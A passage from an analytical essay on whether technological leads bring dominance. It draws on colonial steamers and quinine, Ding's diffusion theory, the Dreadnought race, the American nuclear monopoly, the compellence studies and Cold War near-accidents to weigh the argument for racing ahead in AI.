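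Disease protected much of Africa in a similar way. In 1832 two steamers went up the Niger with 48 Europeans aboard, and only nine came home. In 1854 another steamer made the journey with a crew that took quinine every day, and none of them died of fever. The steamboats worked both times, but they gave Europeans power over the river only once quinine protected their crews from malaria.

Headrick attributes the defeats to technologies that may work only in a particular environment and to societies that may respond in ways the invader does not expect. One such response is to buy the same weapons. In March 1896 an Italian army of about 17,700 invaded the Ethiopian highlands and met some 100,000 men at Adowa, most of them armed with firearms that Emperor Menelik II had bought abroad, partly from Italy. About 6,000 on the Italian side died, and Ethiopia stayed independent for another forty years.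 According to Restating the Obvious, Headrick thinks the advantage had been shrinking well before then. Britain had taken India with few resources, but France needed far more to take Algeria, where it had more than 100,000 soldiers by 1846.

A reviewer in the journal Connections concluded that Headrick's second book complements his first, though it seems to undermine it. The tools made conquest easier without guaranteeing it. That seems right, and it means that even a very wide technological lead can bring dominance only if it suits the place and the opponent.

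### Monopoly or spread?

The dominance argument today usually concerns rivals who are both industrial powers and can both read the same scientific papers. According to the older theory about such rivals, power goes to the country with a monopoly on innovation in the newest industries (called leading sectors), such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or synthetic chemicals in the nineteenth. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, wrote that great powers of the past became hegemons because they had a "near-monopoly on innovation" in such industries. Historians such as Paul Kennedy popularized the idea, according to a review published by the IMF (2024). If the theory is correct, a government should try to be first and should stop its discoveries from leaking abroad.

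Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that economic leadership goes to the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy. A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computing, is used across most of an economy. It keeps improving for decades, and it brings its full benefits only when people change other things to suit it. Factory owners, for example, had to rearrange their machines before electric motors did them much good. The spread of a technology from inventors to users is called diffusion. "Technologies only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users," Ding said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*.

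In his theory, the speed of diffusion depends mainly on how many ordinary engineers a country trains. A few brilliant scientists can found an industry, but other industries need thousands of competent people to install, adapt and repair the equipment.

Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. The older theory predicts that the winning country gains early, by inventing in a few fast-growing industries, while Ding's predicts that the gains come decades after the invention, through adoption across many industries at once.

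Britain in the first Industrial Revolution is usually the main example for the older theory because of its cotton mills. Ding puts more weight on the spread of machinery through many trades, which Britain achieved because it had a large class of practical mechanics. They learned at places such as the mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working men. On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels research institute, Ding said his book is not meant to be the "end-all be-all" account of why Britain became a great power. The book is about how technology helped, if technology was what drove Britain's rise.

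The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is a better test of the theories. Germany had the best chemists and made the great majority of the world's synthetic dyes, so under the older theory it should have become the most productive economy. Instead, the United States did, through machine tools and interchangeable parts. A milling machine that cut rifle parts could be adapted for sewing machines, then bicycles, then cars, and American colleges trained mechanical engineers who could make these changes.

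Japan is the hardest case for the older theory to explain. By the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and made most of the world's memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. American companies used computers in far more of the economy, and U.S. productivity surged in the 1990s. Between 2000 and 2005 the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan.

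A small calculation shows how a slower inventor can lose to a faster user. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a technology will eventually raise a country's output by 30 per cent, and that the gain grows evenly as use spreads. Country A starts first and takes 40 years to adopt it fully, so it gains 0.75 points a year. Country B starts five years later but needs only 25 years, so it gains 1.2 points a year. A's advantage peaks at 3.75 points, on the day B begins. B draws level when

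0.75 × *t* = 1.2 × (*t* − 5),

which is a little over 13 years after A started. By year 30, B has the full 30 per cent and A has 22.5. If B had adopted no faster than A, however, it would have stayed 3.75 points behind for 35 years, so the head start is worth something whenever the follower is not the better user. The sum also assumes that A cannot use its early lead to stop B from catching up.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, raise several doubts about Ding's theory. David Kang thinks Japan failed for the simpler reason that it had too few people. He also blames its politics, which delayed economic reform for decades. Ding answers that the challenge was real, since Japan's output per person reached about 85 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s and its total output 71 per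 cent. Japan had half of America's population, so the two figures cannot both rest on the same measure of prices, and the comparison is loose. Population seems a serious rival explanation for why Japan never became the larger economy, but it helps less in explaining why Japanese output per person stopped gaining on America's.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen note that a country with an early monopoly on a technology might be the most likely to spread it widely, which would make being first hard to distinguish from using the technology best. They accept Japan as evidence that a country can do one without the other. They also ask whether diffusion sometimes follows from a country's ambitions instead of causing its rise, and point out that the countries best at spreading technology do not always become hegemons.

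Drezner finds Ding's theory persuasive about the past but not very useful for policy, because nobody can be sure which new technology is general-purpose until it has spread. Ding replies that researchers can make a reasonable guess from patents, by counting how many technical fields mention a new technology. That count would probably have identified computing by 1980, but his theory draws on only three industrial revolutions, and three cases can fit more than one theory. His statistical test across many countries links training in software engineering to the spread of computers, which supports the part of his theory about skills more than the part about great powers.

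Winning Ding's contest also gives a country less power over others than the word "dominate" suggests. The United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy around the turn of the twentieth century. It did not conquer Britain, and within two decades the two countries were fighting on the same side. The harm to Britain from being overtaken, *L* in the inequality at the start, depended much more on which country overtook it than on losing the lead.

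### Electricity on the battlefield

Economic leadership matters to strategists partly because it pays for armies. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) use the case of electricity to examine whether general-purpose technologies affect military strength in the same slow, broad way.

People at the time expected electric weapons. A 1911 magazine article described the wars of 1950, in which invisible currents would blow up the enemy's ammunition from afar. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical instruments for aiming guns, all of which took decades to spread. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers disliked anything that let someone ashore give orders on their ships. Electricity had its largest effect indirectly, through electrified factories that made mass production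 possible. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany together.

Armed forces could not manage this by themselves. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army had built its coastal forts to run on direct current but eventually had to switch to alternating current, because that was what commercial power companies supplied.

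Russia's armed forces made a determined effort to adopt electrical technology. They trained scientists, subsidised companies and sent people abroad to study, and in 1904 the Russian navy was the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical firms and imported critical parts. At Tannenberg, in August 1914, one of its two armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse sets. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners. It took Russia until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

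Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia fell behind in electricity simply because it was poor and badly run. Submarines arrived in the same years but had few uses outside war. If general backwardness were the explanation, Russian submarines should have been bad too, but the best of them matched foreign designs. Russia launched the first submarine built to lay mines, and in the Baltic one class of its boats sank eight merchant ships, compared with fifteen for the British. Russia could copy a single weapon with a small group of skilled people, but not an electrical industry.

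The comparison covers only one pair of countries, and the Russian generals at Tannenberg made many mistakes unrelated to telephones. Still, it suggests that imitation does not always erase a lead. Ding and Dafoe argue that a commercial technology can entrench the leading powers if those powers also have the strongest civilian industries. They wrote partly against scholars, including Drezner, who expected such technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Their account supports the dominance argument insofar as some leads do last, but those leads rest on training and a broad industrial base, neither of which a government can produce by hurrying.

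### HMS *Dreadnought*

The standard example of the opposite kind of lead, in a single weapon, is the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought*. When it entered service in December 1906, little more than a year after work on it began, it made every other battleship in the world second-rate. Earlier battleships usually carried four heavy guns and made about 18 knots, while *Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns and turbines that drove it at 21 knots. Electrical range-finding and communications let officers direct all those guns together at long range.

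The Royal Navy had around forty older battleships, roughly twice as many as Germany, and *Dreadnought* immediately reduced the value of that lead. Germany now trailed by only one ship of the new type. Its first entered service in October 1909, less than three years after *Dreadnought*, and three sister ships followed within months.

The British government had reasons to build the first dreadnought. The US Congress had authorised similar ships in March 1905, and Japan had begun one of its own, so another navy would have built one if Britain had not. British yards also worked faster than any others, and Britain came to need that speed. In 1909 a scare over German shipbuilding produced the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government, which had been divided between four new ships and six, ordered eight.

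When war began in August 1914, Britain had 20 dreadnought battleships in service and Germany had 13, with the first of four more just joining. Britain also had nine battlecruisers, which were faster ships with thinner armour, to Germany's four. In their account of the naval race in *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch say Germany led by four dreadnoughts to two in 1908. That cannot be right for ships in service, because Germany had none until 1909.

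Within about three years, rivals had erased the head start *Dreadnought* gave Britain, and Britain stayed ahead by building more ships than Germany did. That lead helped Britain keep the German fleet in port for most of the war and cut off Germany's trade with a blockade. But the weapon that came closest to defeating Britain was the submarine, which most navies had neglected while they focused on battleships. The only enemy vessel *Dreadnought* sank was a German submarine, which it rammed in 1915. By 1922 Britain had agreed to naval equality with the United States, which had the industry to outbuild it.

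James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, traces talk of arms races back to this contest and thinks it a poor guide to AI. He writes that people could at least count battleships, although they couldn't tell from a count whether a navy could use them well. With AI, there is no agreement on what to count. He expects the country that adapts best to technological change to do better economically, but doubts that this would let it rule others.

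### Does anyone win the electricity race?

The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, arguing that no country came to rule the others by leading in electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich, but every developed country now has all three technologies. In most fields, he argues, a country two years behind has slightly worse machines, as when America's rivals had somewhat less stealthy aircraft.

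Alexander allows exceptions for technologies that a country either has or lacks, such as nuclear weapons, which the next section covers, or an AI that suddenly began to improve itself without limit. He criticizes people who dismiss worries about alignment because AI is just another technology, but refuse to slow down because whoever gets it first will win everything. He says they can't consistently hold both views, because a short delay would do little harm if AI is like electricity, and the worries about alignment are serious if it is like the bomb.

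The complaint is fair to anyone who makes both claims at once, but he oversimplifies the history. He says electricity gave America no special advantage and did not change the overall balance of power. Yet American factories electrified early and thoroughly, and they armed much of the Allied side in the Second World War. Every developed country has electricity now, but it mattered a good deal in 1914 and 1941 which countries were using more of it, and a lead can decide a war even if it disappears within fifty years.

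Prasad and Welch base their case on that kind of gap in time. They distinguish a definite race, such as a marathon, where only the order at the finish matters, from an indefinite race, which has no finish and where a competitor can be in danger whenever it is behind. They compare the second kind to two hikers running from a bear, each of whom only has to outrun the other. They think AI is an indefinite race. If China caught up even briefly and did not expect to stay level, its leaders might feel they had to move against Taiwan now or never. Prasad and Welch borrow the term "temporal claustrophobia" for this feeling. One of their examples is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 because it expected to grow more dependent on America every year it waited.

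This is a better argument than the slogan that leaders win, because it doesn't depend on permanent victory. But the Japanese example also supports a different conclusion. Japan attacked the United States because it was far weaker and expected to get weaker still. A steadily growing American lead could put China's leaders in the same position, and following the advice to stay as far ahead as possible would then cause the war it was supposed to deter. Which of the two dangers is greater depends on what the weaker side expects as well as on the size of the lead.

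Their argument about production is stronger. They point out that American car factories could switch to making tanks and aircraft because the country already had a large civilian industry, and that the Allies' economic strength eventually overwhelmed enemies who had started the war with better equipment. A German, Karl Benz, had built the first practical car, but in 1942 the number of factories that could make engines mattered more, which again illustrates Ding's point.

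A country that hopes to follow instead of lead still has to advance. Germany could answer *Dreadnought* in three years because it already had first-rate shipyards, steelworks and gunmakers, and Menelik needed money and suppliers before he could arm his soldiers. Nothing in this record supports giving up on a major technology and hoping to catch up later if necessary. A follower does have some freedom over timing. It can let others make the early mistakes, and it can test a system for longer before relying on it, as long as it keeps training people who could build one.

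### What kind of lead pays

The technological leads that let one society rule another were enormous, and none came from winning a race. China was not racing Britain to build steamers. Britain's lead when it sent the steamer *Nemesis* had grown over several generations of industrial growth, and the ministers who sent the ship inherited it. When rivals are both advancing, hurrying to finish a year sooner gains at most a year's lead, and accidents or resistance along the way can shorten it.

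How long a technological lead lasts depends on how hard the technology is to copy. When Commodore Matthew Perry took American steamers into Tokyo Bay in 1853, the Japanese had nothing to match them. The next year their government signed the treaty Perry wanted, and the country then set about learning the technology. In 1905 a Japanese fleet, led by a flagship built in England, destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima. Japan had taken about fifty years to catch up. Germany took three to match the dreadnought, a single design that a country with good shipyards could study and reproduce. The time rivals take to copy advances in AI, discussed later, limits how large *d* can be, where *d* is the amount by which advancing lowers the chance that a rival comes to dominate.

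Breadth of use is the part of a lead that rivals find hardest to take away, and it also bears on the moral objection. Most objections concern one application of a technology, such as a weapon or a method of surveillance. A country that declines one use of a general-purpose technology keeps all the others, along with the engineers and factories that its power mostly rests on. If electric death rays had been possible and one government had refused to build them, it would still have had telephones, searchlights and assembly lines. It might have lost a battle to a country that built them, but the refusal alone would not have cost it the larger economic contest. Refusing the whole technology would have done more damage. A country that refused electricity altogether in 1890 would have entered the First World War in a worse state than Russia.

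## What did being ahead in nuclear weapons achieve?

Unlike electricity, the atomic bomb has a single use, and a country either has it or lacks it. In August 1945 only the United States had it. The Americans had begun work because they feared a German bomb, and they ended the war with the largest economy in the world and a chief rival, the Soviet Union, that had just lost some 27 million people. No state since has come closer to the lead that the dominance argument promises. The monopoly lasted four years, long enough to compare what the United States wanted in that time with what it got.

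### The monopoly of 1945 to 1949

American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians disagree about how much the bombs mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) count Japan as a plausible success for nuclear compellence, which means using threats to make another state change what it is doing rather than to deter it from acting.

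American leaders had less success with the Soviet Union. They wanted free elections in Poland, more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, and Soviet troops out of northern Iran. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, Vyacheslav Molotov teased the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, by asking whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes joked that he would pull it out if the Russians did not stop stalling. The Russians kept stalling, and the meeting ended without agreement.

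The stockpile in those years was tiny. The American figures below come from declassified government records, and the Soviet ones are estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | Japan surrenders; the London talks fail |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | Soviet troops leave Iran |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | Communists win a rigged election in Poland |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | Communists take power in Czechoslovakia; the Berlin blockade begins |
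| 1949 | 170 | 1 | The blockade ends; first Soviet test; Communists win in China |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | The Korean War begins |

The early arsenal was weaker than even these numbers suggest. In April 1947 the officials in charge of it told President Harry Truman that not one bomb was assembled and ready to use. Joseph Stalin did not know the exact count, but he guessed that it was low. In September 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and that there were too few of them to decide a war. He was less calm in private. Two weeks after Hiroshima he had put Lavrenti Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

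In Eastern Europe the American nuclear monopoly achieved almost nothing. By the end of 1948 Communist governments ruled Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet troops were still in most of the places they had been in 1945.

The Soviet withdrawal from Iran looks more like a success for American nuclear power, though Stalin had other reasons to leave. Soviet troops stayed in the north of the country past the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946, then left by early May. Truman told reporters in 1952 that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but the White House corrected him the same day, and historians have never found one. Iran had taken its complaint to the United Nations with American support, and its prime minister had promised the Soviet Union an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament rejected the following year. Stalin's decision not to land troops on Hokkaido, in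 northern Japan, is a better candidate for a quiet concession. He asked for half of the island in August 1945, Truman refused, and Stalin called off the landing. The bomb may have influenced him, but so may the large American force about to occupy Japan.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent about sixty B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, but none had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. An airlift of some 277,000 flights saved the city by delivering more than two million tons of coal, food and other supplies. Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but didn't shoot any down. Fear of the bomb might explain that restraint, although Stalin also had good reason to avoid a conventional war with the United States. He lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he had asked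 for.

### Why the leader did not disarm its rival

Several people urged the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the campaign for nuclear disarmament, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In 1950 the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

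One obstacle was that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. A committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reached this conclusion in May 1949 after studying the current war plan, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The Soviet Union had lost ten times as many people in the war against Germany and kept fighting. The committee also concluded that the Red Army would still be able to overrun Western Europe.

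Truman also had scruples. During the Berlin crisis he told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. In September 1950 he said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. These convictions are hard to separate from the military obstacle, since a president who expects a war to go badly loses little by condemning it. But they complicate step 3 of the dominance argument, that a society must win to keep the power to act on its morals. A government that keeps its morals will refuse to do some of the things that make a lead valuable, so it gets less dominance from the same weapons than a government without morals would.

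The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when Soviet scientists exploded a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in Kazakhstan. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given them the design. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date, and Groves had expected the monopoly to last much longer. Most estimates are that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so better security would probably only have delayed the end of the monopoly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord similarly thinks key ideas in AI would leak even under security like that at Los Alamos, and rivals would stay close behind.

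The United States still had about sixty warheads for every Soviet one in 1950. That October China, which had no nuclear weapons, sent its army into Korea to fight American troops.

### Do nuclear weapons help a state get its way?

Four years of one rivalry are too little evidence to judge how useful nuclear weapons are in general, so political scientists have collected larger numbers of cases. Two articles in the January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* report findings that seem to conflict.

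In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined whether nuclear-armed states are better at compellence, which means using threats of force to make another state change its behaviour. Their dataset covers about 210 such threats made between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as successful if the target met all the demands without the threatening state having to fight a serious war. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and other states about 32 per cent. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no reliable advantage in having nuclear weapons.

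They argue that a compellent threat works best when the challenger can seize what it wants if the target refuses, and can carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. They are little help in taking a province intact, and any state that used one over a border dispute would face outrage from the rest of the world.

Kroenig (2013) used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, a widely used collection, to study crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He entered each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, which gave him 52 observations from 20 crises. States with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 54 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for states with the smaller one.

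He explains this with the theory of brinkmanship, in which neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war but each can raise the risk of one until the other gives in. Let *v* be what a state gains if it wins the crisis, *c* what it loses in a nuclear war, and *p* the probability of that war. Standing firm is worth it, compared with backing down and gaining nothing, as long as

(1 − *p*) × *v* > *p* × *c*, or *p* < *v* ÷ (*v* + *c*).

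If *v* is 1 and *c* is 99, the state will accept a risk of up to 1 per cent. If it has enough weapons to destroy part of the enemy's arsenal first, reducing *c* to 49, it will accept up to 2 per cent. It can then outlast an opponent that will accept only 1 per cent. By the same inequality, a state can also nearly double its tolerance for risk by caring twice as much about the dispute.

Much depends on how far a bigger arsenal lowers *c*. In 1968 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, gave Congress estimates that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of its industry, while 800 would kill 39 per cent of the population and destroy 77 per cent of industry. A country that eliminated half of an 800-warhead attack would still be ruined, so its leaders might not feel much braver. *Survivability not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff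 and Strezhnev, re-examines Kroenig's finding and, as its title suggests, puts more weight on whether a state's weapons could survive an attack than on whether it has more of them.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kroenig thinks the fault lies in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, he pointed out that the only consistent predictor of a threat's success in their main results was whether the challenger made a show of force. Conventional military power and the stakes did not predict success. Some results in the online appendix suggested that nuclear weapons made a challenger less likely to succeed and that militarily weaker states did better. He called these findings bizarre and concluded that the dataset's coding somehow favoured weaker states.

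The complaint deserves attention, but by Kroenig's own count the nuclear handicap was statistically significant in only 10 of 29 versions of the analysis. One of his readers also suggested a less alarming explanation, that weak states may make demands only when they expect to get their way, while strong states can risk being refused. Kroenig answered that Sechser and Fuhrmann had ruled this out, but that is very difficult to do with records of threats that states chose to make.

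His own result has a different weakness, because it depends on how a few outcomes are judged. The better-armed state won in 54 per cent of the 26 pairs, or 14, and its opponent won in 15 per cent, or 4. If no pair produced two winners, the better-armed state prevailed in 14 of the 18 pairs that had a winner. A fair coin comes up heads 14 or more times in 18 about 1.5 per cent of the time, so chance looks like a poor explanation. But if another researcher credited two of those 14 victories to the other side, the total would fall to 12 out of 18, and a coin comes up heads at least that often about 12 per cent of the time.

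The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is usually counted as an American win because the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. But President John Kennedy also promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Downes and Glaser conclude that both states achieved some success.

The two articles also measure different things, so both could be right. Kroenig counts a state as winning a crisis if it gets what it wanted, even if it only wanted to keep what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. A large arsenal could therefore help a state hold on to Berlin without helping another state take it.

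As Downes and Glaser argue, neither study directly tests nuclear threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data include 50 compellent threats by states that had nuclear weapons, but few were threats to use them. Kroenig treats every crisis between nuclear states as a nuclear crisis, though the weapons played no visible part in most of them. Dan Reiter made a similar point in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* on Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, noting that a traffic officer carries a gun, but that is probably not why drivers follow her directions. Reiter counted only 19 overt nuclear threats in the record behind the book.

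Downes and Glaser arrive at an even lower number. They count only demands to change the status quo that were backed by an open or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon, and they find ten since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and over Cuba, and the second of two Soviet threats to China during their 1969 border conflict. That success rate is close to the one Sechser and Fuhrmann found for states without nuclear weapons, though ten cases are too few for a reliable percentage.

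### Selection, and the crises that never happened

All of these success rates are hard to interpret because states decide whether to enter a crisis. If a country has a few dozen warheads and its rival has thousands, its leaders know this beforehand, and in most quarrels they will give way early. If they stand firm, they probably care enough about the issue to risk ruin, and the stronger side then faces an opponent that has already not been deterred by its arsenal. Downes and Glaser argue that in crises that do escalate, the opponents tend to be well matched in combined power and commitment, so the size of their arsenals no longer predicts who will win.

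They make an exception for weapons that come as a surprise. Japan's leaders had chosen to fight on in 1945 without knowing that the bomb existed, and then had a week to take it into account. On this account, a breakthrough weapon gives the most leverage when its owner first reveals it. After that, rivals plan around it, as Stalin did.

In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin find that the state with more weapons tends to win crises when the two arsenals are of similar size. In their analysis, a vastly larger arsenal gives no advantage in the crises that occur, because the weaker state lets a dispute become a crisis only if backing down would also threaten its existence.

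The same reasoning gives some support to proponents of nuclear superiority. If weak states usually concede before a crisis begins, any dataset of crises will miss the main benefit of a lead. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, whose work Downes and Glaser summarise, found that states with a nuclear monopoly win crises more often, and that the advantage shrinks or vanishes once both sides have the weapons. Between 1945 and 1949, the Soviet Union may have made silent concessions over Hokkaido and perhaps Iran. These would be a benefit of the American lead, but far short of dominance. However, the Soviet Union was an unusually determined opponent in those years.

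The question still affects policy because some American strategists want the United States to seek nuclear superiority again so that it can make Russia or China back down. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) rejects both the strategists' theory and their reading of past crises.

### What the long race cost

After 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union built far more weapons than they needed to frighten each other. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986. Mistaken American fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s helped accelerate the buildup.

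Stephen Schwartz and colleagues estimated in the Brookings Institution's *Atomic Audit* (1998) that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars. That was 29 per cent of its military spending in those years. Making the warheads accounted for only about 7 per cent of the total, because the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried them cost far more. No comparable audit exists for the Soviet Union.

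In the inequality, this money is part of *C*, the cost of advancing, as are the cancers that uranium miners and people living downwind of the test sites developed. Defenders of the race reply that the money bought the United States a very large benefit, the collapse of its rival.

### Did the race break the Soviet Union?

Some argue that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to keep up with American weapons, above all the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence system that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. This is partly true. Most Western estimates put Soviet military spending at 15 per cent or more of national output, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted arms control partly to free resources for the civilian economy.

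If American programmes of the 1980s had bankrupted the Soviet Union, however, Soviet military spending should have jumped in response. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein pointed out in *Reagan and the Russians* (1994) that revised CIA estimates show it stayed roughly level through the decade. Soviet scientists advised Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures could defeat a missile shield, and in 1987 he stopped making his other arms proposals conditional on limits to the shield. The price of oil, the country's main export, fell by more than half in 1986. Gorbachev loosened controls on speech and the economy, nationalist movements grew in the republics, and he mostly declined to suppress them by force. A heavy military burden does not bring down a government by itself, since North Korea has carried one at least as heavy for decades.

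A better version of the claim concerns technology in general. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told an American visitor in 1983 that American children played with computers while the Soviet defence ministry did not have them in every office. He said his country could never catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that relative economic and technological decline left Soviet leaders little choice but to retrench. Their argument is persuasive about why Gorbachev sought a settlement with the West, but it is weaker on why the Soviet state dissolved two years after the Berlin Wall came down.

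Ogarkov envied the kind of lead Ding describes, the broad use of a general-purpose technology. The Soviet Union lost the Cold War even though it had led in warheads since about 1978 and had built the largest nuclear arsenal in history.

### Two near-accidents

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers tried to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface by dropping small explosive charges. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow, and the heat inside was almost unbearable. By one officer's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank who happened to be aboard, calmed him down. Other accounts place the most dangerous moment slightly later, when the submarine had surfaced and an American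 aircraft fired near it. Some veterans doubt that a launch was ever close.

The United States had about eight warheads for every Soviet one that day. Kroenig's theory is that such a margin lets a government run greater risks, and perhaps it helped Kennedy stand firm. But it could not have influenced the decision of an exhausted captain who had no contact with either government.

In the second case the danger came from a new Soviet early-warning system, which used satellites and had been in service for only about a year. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, it reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were at their worst in two decades. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new system and reasoned that nobody would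 start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported the alert as a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack, but they would have had only minutes to decide.

People disagree about whether these incidents show that the safeguards worked. In each case a sensible officer stopped the mistake, but nobody had designed the system to work that way. Arkhipov was on B-59 because he was chief of staff of its flotilla and had to sail on one of the four submarines. Shaw (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons*, a review of David Holloway's history of the same name, writes of leaders' "wild overestimation" of their control over whether nuclear war would happen.

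### How survival distorts the record

The nuclear race ended without a nuclear war, which makes it look safer than it was. The earlier calculation about competing societies showed how survivorship bias can hide a danger that threatens everyone. The Cold War raises the question of how much the absence of a nuclear war should change a reasonable person's view of the risk.

Suppose a historian in 1945 sees two possibilities as equally likely. Either the coming race is fairly safe, with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war by 1990, or it is dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance. In 1990 there has been no war. The probability that the race was dangerous all along is then

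0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.99),

or about 34 per cent. The peaceful outcome has moved her from one in two to one in three. She has some reason to feel better about the race, but she would be making a mistake if she concluded that the people who had worried about it were foolish. The bias is stronger among the strategists of Washington and Moscow, who draw most of the lessons from the Cold War, because they or their teachers would have been among the first to die if it had gone differently.

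Near-accidents help correct the error because they give some evidence of how great the danger was, even though no war came. This evidence is imperfect because governments hid the incidents for decades, witnesses misremember, and a story about an officer who prevented a catastrophe is more appealing than one about an officer who filed a routine report.

Matthew Rendall considers how such a technology becomes permanent in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He calls reliance on nuclear weapons "a recipe for catastrophe" in the long run, and sees part of the explanation for their hold in the belief that they make war less frequent. A technology can do exactly that and still be a bad bargain. Imagine that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight, on average, one war every 50 years that killed 50 million people. With them, they fight one every 500 years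 that kills a billion. The weapons have made war ten times rarer and doubled the average number of deaths, from one million a year to two million. Yet in any given period of 50 years there is about a 90 per cent chance that no such war occurs. Nine generations in ten would look back on their own experience and judge that the weapons had served them well. (These numbers are made up, and they matter. If the nuclear war killed 200 million, the weapons would save lives on average.)

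### What the defenders can claim

Apart from China and the United States in Korea, no two great powers have fought a large war against each other since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the long peace and gave nuclear weapons part of the credit. American and Soviet leaders were far more careful with each other than the leaders of 1914 had been, and several of them said that the bomb was the reason. The political scientist John Mueller disagreed, because he thought that leaders who had lived through the Second World War needed no further warning. Both explanations fit the Cold War, and there is no similar case that could help decide between them. If Gaddis is right, though, the benefit came from mutual deterrence, which is an argument for the balance that followed the American monopoly more than for the monopoly itself.

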